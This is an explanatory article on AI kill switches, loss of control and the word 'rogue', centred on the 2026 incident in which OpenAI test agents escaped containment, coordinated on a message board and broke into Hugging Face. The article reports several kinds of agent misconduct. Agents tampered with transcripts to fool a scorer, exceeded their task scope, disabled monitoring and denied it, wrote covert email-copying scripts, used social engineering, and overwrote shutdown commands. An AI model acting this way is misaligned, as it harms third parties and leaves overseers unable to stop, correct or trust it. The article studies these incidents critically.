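# Can an AI system that can be switched off be out of control? Shutdown, loss of control and the meaning of "rogue AI"

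## What is being asked when people ask whether a haltable AI can be out of control?

Loss of control, in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Researchers and governments disagree about which of those abilities people must lose, and for how long. Newspapers took up the question in July 2026, when AI systems that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools for developers.

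Many journalists used the word "rogue". The German broadcaster DW reported in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) that an agent "went rogue" and that OpenAI had lost control. The headline of The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) continues with "Have we lost control?"

A common reply is that somebody could have switched the system off. President Trump made a general version of this point when he said that people will "always have something to stop them", as quoted in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A kill switch, or off switch, is any means of stopping a system. Tom's Guide's consumer explainer *AI gone wild* lists such switches among the reasons readers need not worry.

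Readers have debated this in letters to the Los Angeles Times. Julie May (2026), in *There is no rogue AI, only rogue program directors*, wrote that technology executives direct the programming and use of AI and are therefore responsible for its output. Her objection to the word "rogue" is about responsibility, and it would apply even to a system that nobody could stop. Jack Debes (2026), in *The only way to slow AI is to stop building power plants*, expected a smarter AI to defeat any kill switch. He wanted to deprive AI of electricity and computing power instead, which is also a way of stopping machines, but on the scale of a national grid.

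The dispute is partly about the facts of what the operators could have stopped and when, and partly about what counts as control. Two people can agree on everything that happened to the servers and still disagree about whether anyone was in control of them.

### Agents, sandboxes and misalignment

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a goal by taking a series of actions with tools. A plain chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent can open email, browse the web, write code and operate other software with little human intervention. The Indian Express points out that an agent's errors can therefore have consequences beyond a single conversation. One model can also run as many agents at once. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and each agent is a separate running process that uses them, so ending one process doesn't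 change the weights or stop the other agents.

Developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the software can reach. Such limits are called containment. Software in a sandbox often needs something from outside, such as a code library, and the connection used to bring it in may also give the software a way out.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Tom's Guide compares it to a navigation app that is asked for the fastest way to the airport and chooses a route through a playground, because nobody has told it to keep off lawns and pavements. The app follows the request as worded, without malice, but the wording leaves out something any human driver would know. Misalignment can also go further, with a system pursuing something nobody asked for at all.

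The Indian Express distinguishes two research approaches to the problem. Work on alignment tries to make a system reliably pursue what its developers meant. Work on external control and security assumes that an agent may misbehave, perhaps even act as an adversary, and tries to prevent harm when it does. The safeguards include sandboxes, limits on passwords and network access, monitoring, logs and an off switch. Engineers install an off switch in case the system is misaligned, so its presence is very weak evidence about whether the system is aligned.

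### What "halting" can refer to

Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, compared an AI kill switch to the one big switch that shuts off all the machines in a factory. He told Peter Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that for AI such a switch is more an aspiration than a reality. Part of the problem is that "it", in "switch it off", can refer to things of very different sizes.

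The smallest thing that can be switched off is a single run. In *Can We Shut Down AI?*, an explainer by the news agency AFP that NDTV reprinted, Nicolas Papernot, a computer-security specialist at the University of Toronto, defines a kill switch as the ability to interrupt what an agent is doing. Whoever deployed the agent can do this by cutting off its computing power. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of Salesforce, already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" with finer control. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. It also blocks the credentials that the agent needs to do its work.

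Stopping every copy of an AI is harder than stopping one. Papernot imagines an AI that spreads a computer worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. Defenders would have to interrupt all the copies simultaneously, "device by device by device". A company knows where to look for copies running in its own data centres, but it may not know where to look once they run on strangers' machines.

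A company can also withdraw a model so that no customer or employee can run it. Legislators have mostly had this kind of halting in mind. The AI Kill Switch Act, which US congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. According to DW, the bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Withdrawing a model stops the agent that misbehaved, but it also cuts off any hospital or bank that relies on the model.

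On the hardware side, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial", since one can unplug a cable. Unplugging the power cable stops the system computing, whereas unplugging the network cable may leave it computing but unable to reach anything outside. Nitzberg suggests making each data-centre chip depend on a signal that must arrive every minute for the chip to go on working. People could then halt the chip by no longer sending the signal, and a broken connection would halt it too.

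Vermeer also said that doing any of this on a global scale would be almost impossible. Thierry Poibeau of CNRS, the French national research organisation, gives the reason in the AFP explainer: there are an enormous number of companies, services and pieces of software, and no single person controls AI as a whole. People who say "we can always switch it off" are usually thinking of an AI system running on a company's own servers, while people who say there is no off switch are often thinking of AI in general. Vermeer holds both views, which are consistent because they concern different things.

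None of these measures undoes what an agent has already done. Boursorama's *Environnement confiné, "kill switch", conséquences* describes how Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, sorts AI systems by how hard they are to stop. An emergency stop is feasible while the system stays inside an environment that its operator controls. Stopping everything becomes harder when the agent has permission to act on other software, files or machines, particularly because of the actions it has already triggered. For example, shutting down an agent does not recall an email it has already sent.

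### Where the two sides talk past each other

A loss-of-control incident is a single event in which an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised, whether or not they later stop it. Loss-of-control risk is the chance that a loss of control will happen. Similarly, if a pan of oil catches fire and the cook puts a lid on it, there has still been a fire. Whether the house is likely to burn down one day is a separate question, which depends on how often the cook leaves the room and whether the next fire will be small enough for a lid.

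People often answer a claim about risk with a fact about an incident, or the reverse. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%, a figure that The Moderate Voice's *The A.I. Peril* repeats. Neither OpenAI's ability to stop its agents in July nor the break-in settles whether he is right. An incident can be evidence about a risk, but only with an argument that connects the two. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* raises questions that such an argument would have to answer, including whether a smarter version of the system would have tried to cover its tracks, and whether it would resist being turned off if that would prevent it from getting a good score on its test. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists whose essay The Indian Express summarises, revised some of their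 views after the incidents. They concede that companies had put basic controls in place less well than they had expected, and that agents had become better at exploiting weak environments, but they still do not count the incidents as evidence that humans are losing control of AI.

People also confuse being able to stop a system with being able to direct it. If a car has working brakes but broken steering, the driver can stop it but can't control where it goes while it is moving. Two passengers who agree on these facts may still disagree about whether the car is under control. One may say it is because the brakes work, while the other may say it went out of control when the steering wheel stopped responding. The reverse can also happen, as when a lorry's brakes fail on a mountain road but the driver can still steer it into a gravel escape lane.

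Both judgements appear in commentary on the Hugging Face break-in. *On the Loose* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the incident an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", because the agents entered another company's networks without any human's knowledge or approval. It also notes that the agents never moved themselves off OpenAI's own computers. On this view, a system can go rogue while still running on hardware that its operator owns and can turn off. Anyone who replies that OpenAI could have cut the power is addressing a different question, whether the agents could be stopped.

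The comparison with a car is incomplete, because a driver is normally at the wheel and watching the road, while the operators of an AI agent may be asleep. They may be able to stop the system in principle but not in time. To stop it in time, somebody has to notice the problem, decide to act and carry out the decision before the harm is done.

The Moderate Voice argues that pulling the plug might have worked when computers counted in microseconds but is futile now that they count in picoseconds. But whether a shutdown comes in time seems to depend less on chip speed than on how long the damaging act takes from start to finish, and a break-in may take hours or days even when each step is instantaneous. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which it overhauled after its agents breached Hugging Face, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Under the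 new procedure, Axios reports, an AI monitor reads the reasoning that agents write out as they work and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

Even with an alarm, somebody has to be willing and entitled to act on it. Nitzberg notes that people may have to decide before they have all the information. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that when one company sells another software containing an agent, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer is entitled to shut the agent down. So "its operators can halt it at any time" is a much stronger claim than "its operators can halt it", and people who make the reply do not always say which they mean.

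### Turing's remark of 1951

The reply is about as old as the electronic computer. The Moderate Voice describes "pull the plug" as a comforting suggestion of the 1950s and 60s. The British mathematician Alan Turing considered something like it in a radio talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951 and repeated on 3 July. According to Allan Jones's *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (2004), no sound recording survives, but Turing's script and a BBC transcript do.

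Turing supposed that a machine might come to think more intelligently than people, but allowed that people might still keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* quotes this remark as a joke with a good pinch of common sense in it. In Turing's script, the remark is part of a concession, and he went on to say that even if people could do this, they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He was writing about human pride and did not offer the power switch as a guarantee of safety. In another talk of about the same date, he said that one should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Turning off the power "at strategic moments" also presupposes that someone can tell when those moments have come.

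The same series of broadcasts contains an early version of the argument over direction. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist who spoke ten days before Turing, endorsed the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order, but said they need not know, when they give the orders, what the consequences will be. May, who worked with a team that used an early computer at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the mid-1950s, ends her letter with the motto of those years, "garbage in, garbage out". Turing would have accepted that the orders come from people, but he doubted whether those people can foresee what the machine will do.

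## What happened in the agent incidents of 2026, and when were the agents stopped?

The Hugging Face break-in is the best documented of the year's incidents. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote the latter with one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written-out reasoning. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and its response to the incident was outside their remit. Public knowledge of what OpenAI noticed, and when, therefore rests on OpenAI's own account and the allegations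 in a lawsuit that California filed in November. Both August reports give times in UTC, the international standard time.

### Warnings before the break-in

The agents began communicating during training, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent that could not open a file it needed for its task left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents to upload the file. OpenAI had not meant agents on separate tasks to communicate, but others found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet against the rules. OpenAI does not report that anyone stopped a run in response.

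The next sign came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software through a given flaw. They also saw that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Hacking alerts are hard to interpret during a hacking test. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI assumed the activity was part of the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

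Late on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the shared service. The next day, responders found signs that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and OpenAI paused a number of evaluations. The halt was short, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The on-call staff had known about the message board for more than a week by then, but OpenAI says that neither the board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.

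Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. By its own account, however, people saw unauthorised behaviour in May, June and early July. Each time, either nobody stopped the agents or the stop lasted about two days.

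### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of new ExploitGym agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. On 8 July some of the agents got past their containment and reached the public internet.

That evening an agent started a new message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

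Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, and first ran their own commands there at 16:07. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of these joined in, most of them quickly. OpenAI found that the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and had downloaded four private code repositories. In its own reconstruction, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or to a similar test called CyberGym.

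None of this was part of the task. Under the instructions, each agent was allowed to use only one specified flaw in its target and would fail if it used any other approach. METR found agents that acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope but joined it anyway because they expected it to help the other agents on the board.

The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and Hugging Face both say the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many of them had impossible tasks and needed a way to make a false success look genuine. (Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.) The agents had already worked out the answers the scorer required, but did not submit them because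 they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents attacked Hugging Face partly to get around a check that did not exist.

The attack tailed off in two steps. The first came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR had identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why. It thinks an unexpected outside process probably killed them, because the agents had not been discussing many budgets running out at once, but it did not check the ends of those transcripts to confirm this. OpenAI's table of key events does not list the stop. If someone at OpenAI ended those runs, it cannot have been because of the attack, which OpenAI says it discovered on 20 July.

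The agents that were still running went on to copy Hugging Face's source code in the first hour of 13 July. Later that day Hugging Face locked them out. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to get them off a customer's rented machine that they had been using as a base. Some agents found that their credentials had stopped working. One attributed the errors to an overloaded service and planned to wait until it recovered. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion by cutting off access, but it could not switch off the agents themselves, which were running on OpenAI's computers.

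### How OpenAI found out, and what it stopped

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but that it did not know whose agent it was (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

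An alert at 12:03 on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. Its monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, where agents in ExploitGym runs were attacking the company's infrastructure. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, took control of an underlying server and created an administrator account. At 17:34, agents also solved one of the challenges that the test had set.

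In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside platform. When they contacted Hugging Face, it confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies needed each other's evidence to establish that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced the finding on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

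The agents that broke into Hugging Face had mostly finished or lost their access before OpenAI knew about them. OpenAI does not say how many of them were still running on 19 July. At least some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model. The halt on 19 July interrupted an attack on OpenAI, but by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days.

Withdrawing the model took longer than stopping the runs. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of research models was shut down, and OpenAI had blocked access to the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and models derived from it. Another little-used saved version from the same family was then found, and OpenAI shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the first stop.

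The records of these incidents should be read with some caution. METR had too much material to read by hand, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the analysis. METR caught some of the model's errors and expects that it missed others. Some agents had also tampered with their own transcripts. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which a command appeared to return something other than its real output, although all of these looked like small experiments meant to fool the scorer rather than a human reader. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. The timing of the main events is more certain. METR, OpenAI and Hugging Face all say the intrusion ended on 13 July.

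### Later incidents at OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that on 20 September an agent in a training run left its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If so, the run lasted well beyond the 30 minutes that OpenAI's new procedure gives staff to rule out a false alarm. No court has tested the allegations.

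Five days later, OpenAI announced a much broader halt, a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. Infobae reports that, according to the complaint, the pause lasted only five days and work had resumed by 1 October.

OpenAI had meanwhile started to disclose incidents under a new framework. The first batch contained six, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune on 17 September (*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later, OpenAI disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they had happened, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents caused incidents on Australian government websites and in a foreign government's health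 databases.

On 21 October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents had weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it. Weakened monitoring can affect how soon people notice an incident, because monitoring raised the alarm on 27 June and 19 July.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that, a few weeks earlier, an agent had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It did so after a reset of its context, the working memory that holds what it has read and done so far. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran the scripts and sent no email. The absence of harm was therefore not due to anyone intervening. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist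 prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. All of them happened during cybersecurity tests in which the models had an internet connection by mistake. In three of them, models breached real organisations:

- Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's Claude models, was supposed to attack a fictional company and reached a real business with a similar name. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
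- An internal research model compromised unrelated accounts and then backed off.
- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems installed.

The fourth case involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It tried to abort, and when that failed it got into an outside party's system and read personal details about a user. Hindustan Times does not report how long Anthropic took to notice any of the four cases, or mention anyone stopping the model. It describes only the internal research model as stopping on its own.

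In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported unsanctioned behaviour by models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It found them using social engineering, which means deceiving people to get access or information. Of the 19 actions it recorded, Mythos 5 carried out 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. Hindustan Times doesn't give times for these actions, so we can't compare how quickly anyone noticed them with the other cases.

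### Times to notice and to stop

| Incident | What was unauthorised | When someone noticed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Breaking into another company's servers and copying code and data | Hugging Face by 13 July, within about two and a half days; OpenAI on 20 July, after nine days | Many runs ended on 12 July, cause unknown; Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July |
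| OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | Taking control of internal servers and reading stored secrets | Alert at 12:03 UTC that day | OpenAI began stopping runs at 17:37 UTC |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September (alleged) | Leaving the sandbox and contacting an outside chatbot | Within minutes | Reviewers intervened after two more hours |
| OpenAI email scripts, disclosed 18 November | Writing scripts to copy email secretly | Within a few weeks | The agent never ran them |
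| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, disclosed between July and September | Accessing real organisations' systems and accounts; publishing a malicious package | Hindustan Times gives no time | One model backed off; Hindustan Times mentions no halt of the others |
| UK AI Security Institute tests, reported in August | 19 acts of social engineering | Hindustan Times gives no time | Hindustan Times gives no ending |

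The nine days in the first row run from the first extraction of Hugging Face's data to the day OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. The figure depends on the starting point, since an internal team at OpenAI had seen unauthorised internet access in May, about six weeks before the break-in. The same is true of the second row, because agents had been trying to tamper with OpenAI's internal systems since 9 July, ten days before the alert.

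The table leaves out many incidents. California's complaint says that OpenAI had made 27 public by the time of the lawsuit but had told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks reported incidents across the industry, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, against an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. Some of that rise may come from closer attention after the Hugging Face news rather than from worse behaviour by agents. These counts also leave out incidents nobody has noticed yet, which probably makes the typical time to notice look shorter than it is. Bonta ordered OpenAI to hand over information on 30 September. According to the complaint, the company answered with a 14-page letter about facts it had already disclosed, without the documents he had asked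 for.

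## What do people mean by "rogue AI"?

Journalists, lawyers and safety researchers all called the agents of 2026 "rogue", but not all in the same sense. The word has at least four current meanings. A system with a working off switch can be rogue in any of them, although for two of them this depends on details that people rarely mention.

### Four meanings

In the mildest sense, a rogue system is one that disobeys or exceeds its instructions. The New Indian Express' *Questions we aren't asking of AI* (2026) describes a rogue agent as one that pursues the goal people gave it by "treading unsanctioned paths", not as a machine "that hates us". A system that can be switched off can easily be rogue in this sense. If an agent deletes a file that its user told it to keep, it has disobeyed, even if the user ends the process a second later. This sense is very broad, though. It covers both the July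 break-in and a coding assistant that removed adult content from a user's settings file without saying so.

Other people call a system rogue when it runs or acts without its operator's permission. The Foundation for American Innovation used the word in this sense for the July agents, which acted "without the knowledge or approval of any human". OpenAI's staff had started those agents, so the agents had permission to run but not to do what they did. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports a clearer case of unauthorised running, in which an agent called JARVIS set up and launched a second agent, VISION, without asking its user. A system that can be switched off can also be rogue in this sense, but its operator can end an unauthorised process only after finding out that it exists.

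"Rogue" can also refer to a system's goals. In September 2026 Axios described rogue versions of AI as ones that "act outside human control or pursue goals humans didn't intend". By that definition, a system with an unintended goal counts as rogue even if it is contained and people can switch it off. But an unintended goal is not quite the same as a goal of the system's own. An agent that cheats on a test has departed from what its developers wanted, yet it is still trying to get the score they told it to get. To show that an agent had a goal of its own, researchers would need to see it return to that goal across unrelated tasks.

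In the most alarming sense, a rogue AI is one that resists being stopped. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, wrote that AI systems are "literally going rogue, disobeying instructions, and resisting shutdown". David Krueger is a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal who founded Evitable, which campaigns against developing superintelligence. One of his examples is Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, whose agent began deleting her emails in bulk. It ignored her repeated commands to stop, and she had to do what Krueger calls the digital equivalent of pulling the plug. A typed command works only if the agent acts on it, but ending the process works whether or not the agent responds, so Yue could still stop it. Krueger's account leaves open whether the agent tried to avoid the command or just failed to act on it, which would not be resistance.

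Whether a system that can be switched off can be rogue in this sense depends on whether its resistance works. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's propensity to do something from its capability to do it. For example, a system may take steps to prevent a shutdown without knowing how to succeed. They cite a test in which researchers asked models to shut themselves down midway through a series of maths problems. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to. Overwriting one command is evidence of propensity, but it is much weaker evidence that the researchers could not have stopped the program in some other way.

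### From *R.U.R.* to Axios

Stories about machines that turn on people are much older than the phrase "rogue AI". In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a company sells artificial workers around the world, and the workers revolt and kill almost everyone. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is probably the best-known rogue computer in fiction. It kills four of the five astronauts on board after two of them discuss disconnecting it. HAL could be switched off all along, but the survivor disconnects it, one module at a time, only after those deaths. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) attributes HAL's behaviour to irreconcilable objectives rather than malice.

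In 2023 researchers gave the phrase more definite meanings, but these differed on whether an obedient AI could be rogue. *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, an essay published that May by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large part of humanity. This included an AI that kills because a genocidal person ordered it to. A month later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, classed such orders separately, as malicious use. It kept "rogue AIs" for systems that people find hard to control because the systems game their targets, drift towards other goals, seek power or deceive.

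Both works were mostly about the future. On 27 March 2026, Krueger applied the phrase to three cases from the preceding three weeks. An agent had published an attack on a software engineer who rejected its code, Yue's agent had deleted her emails, and a Chinese agent had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger says nobody knows why the Chinese agent did this. He called the three cases a pattern and concluded that the world needs to shut down advanced AI development. In all three, agents did things they weren't supposed to do, but only Yue's case concerns stopping one, and none comes near the scale of harm in Bengio's definition.

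After the Hugging Face break-in, commentators linked the phrase to the film. In August, Limbago (2026), a computational social scientist, published a newsletter essay under the line that HAL "is no longer theoretical". By September, when Axios gave its definition, a single article could use "rogue" both for systems that might destroy humanity and for the agents that companies were building switches to stop. A reader who learns from such an article that rogue AI has arrived can't easily tell which kind it is.

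### A count that became a headline

On the day Krueger's essay appeared, the American news site Common Dreams began its report on a new study with the words "Artificial intelligence chatbots are increasingly going rogue". The study, *Scheming in the wild*, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, does not use the word "rogue" in its definitions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for what they call scheming-related behaviour, which shows misalignment without concealment or concealment without misalignment. Most of the incidents they counted therefore need not be scheming.

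The researchers searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or shock, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950 posts. They then used a cheap AI model to remove the clearly irrelevant ones, telling it to keep doubtful cases, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post with its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Of these posts, 895 scored 5 or more. The researchers merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

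Most of the 698 only just qualified. The model gave 516 of them a score of 5, meaning that the evidence was clear but had some weakness, such as a partial transcript, a minor act or doubts about credibility. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. The 8 went to the attack on the software engineer Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used code library called matplotlib. The agent's owner later published its standing instructions, which contained no request for anything of the kind. To check the scoring, two human experts also rated 52 posts. Agreement was 0.70 between the experts and 0.77 between Opus 4.6 and their combined view, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

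Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, and this 4.9-fold rise was their most widely repeated result. They also tried to check whether people were just posting more. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. If more posting were the only cause, incidents would probably have risen about as much as posts did, but they rose much faster.

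The increase still has several possible explanations. Companies released a series of models and tools for agents during those five months, and if people ran five times as many agents in March as in October, the count could rise fivefold without any agent behaving worse. Users may also have become better at documenting what they saw, which would push more posts over the threshold. The researchers list all these possibilities and say that their method cannot track how prone models are to scheme.

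User reports are better at showing that something can happen outside a laboratory. Critics of earlier experiments had complained that researchers contrived the situations, which isn't true of these incidents. But users can fake screenshots, and a transcript can't show whether an agent that deleted a database was pursuing some other goal or had misread a request. The researchers say that the more severe harms they found are particularly hard to attribute to strategy. Professionals with confidentiality agreements may be unable to post, so the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher. The count also doesn't record whether each user could have stopped the agent.

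Later accounts left out much of this. Common Dreams wrote that chatbots were scheming nearly five times as often as in October, treating a rise in reports as a rise in frequency. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, makes a similar error in its title. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* does the same, and also gives the number of transcripts as "over 18,000", a tenth of the real figure.

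Sceptics misread the count as well. The Indian website Sify divided 698 by roughly 180,000, got 0.39%, and concluded that AI shows no scheming 99.61% of the time. But the 180,000 posts were those left after a filter had discarded nearly 95% of a collection already limited to posts with suspicious words, so they don't represent ordinary use. Nobody outside the companies knows the total number of conversations, so outsiders can't calculate a percentage of this kind.

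METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a much smaller catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR scores each case separately for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. It found elements of both in 25 cases, but only five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor. Separate scores make it harder to mistake disobedience for scheming, which a single word like "rogue" makes easy.

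### Does the word impute intention?

Many people who dislike the word "rogue" say it implies that software has a mind. According to the Indian Express, Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge University, thinks words such as "deceptive", "scheming" and "rogue" can imply intentions that the behaviour doesn't establish.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, develop this worry by comparing research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 70s to teach apes to use language. The trainers lived with their animals, noted the most impressive signs and published the anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously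 prompting the signs.

AI research most resembles the ape research when experimenters supply the motive themselves. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", then reported that it had disabled an oversight mechanism to do so. The count of posts on X avoids this fault but shares another with the ape research, because people post the startling exchanges and not the thousands of dull ones. Terrace, by contrast, kept everything. The UK AI Security Institute also paid for the count. Summerfield and colleagues want control conditions and clearer theories because they think the risk deserves to be taken seriously.

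*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026), written with Nobel Suhendra, makes a bolder version of the objection. Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, thinks the idea of rogue AI contains a contradiction. The machine people fear pursues a harmless request so single-mindedly that it will deceive, seize resources and remove anyone in the way. A chess engine does pursue its goal literally, never registering that a game is pointless, but it works in a closed world with a fixed goal, and nobody suspects it of going rogue. To be dangerous in the open world, a machine would need general intelligence, which for Archer and Suhendra includes the ability to notice that a plan has become absurd and to question it. They conclude that a machine general enough to be all-powerful would not carry out the absurd command. They call today's language models "plot extenders", which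 continue a story from within and cannot question it, and they take the incidents as signs of where the models' generality ends.

Much depends on whether a system that can see that a plan is absurd, or that other people would object to it, will also be inclined to stop. Humans often carry on anyway, as a fraudster does when he knows what his victims would want. Some of the July agents likewise joined an attack that they had described in writing as out of scope. Archer and Suhendra could reply that writing down an objection is just another way of extending the plot. That may be so, but a system that cannot question its plans can still break into a company and do serious damage without being all-powerful. They accept that AI poses risks, and their argument counts against the idea of a godlike but stupid machine but leaves open whether AI could be "rogue" in a milder sense.

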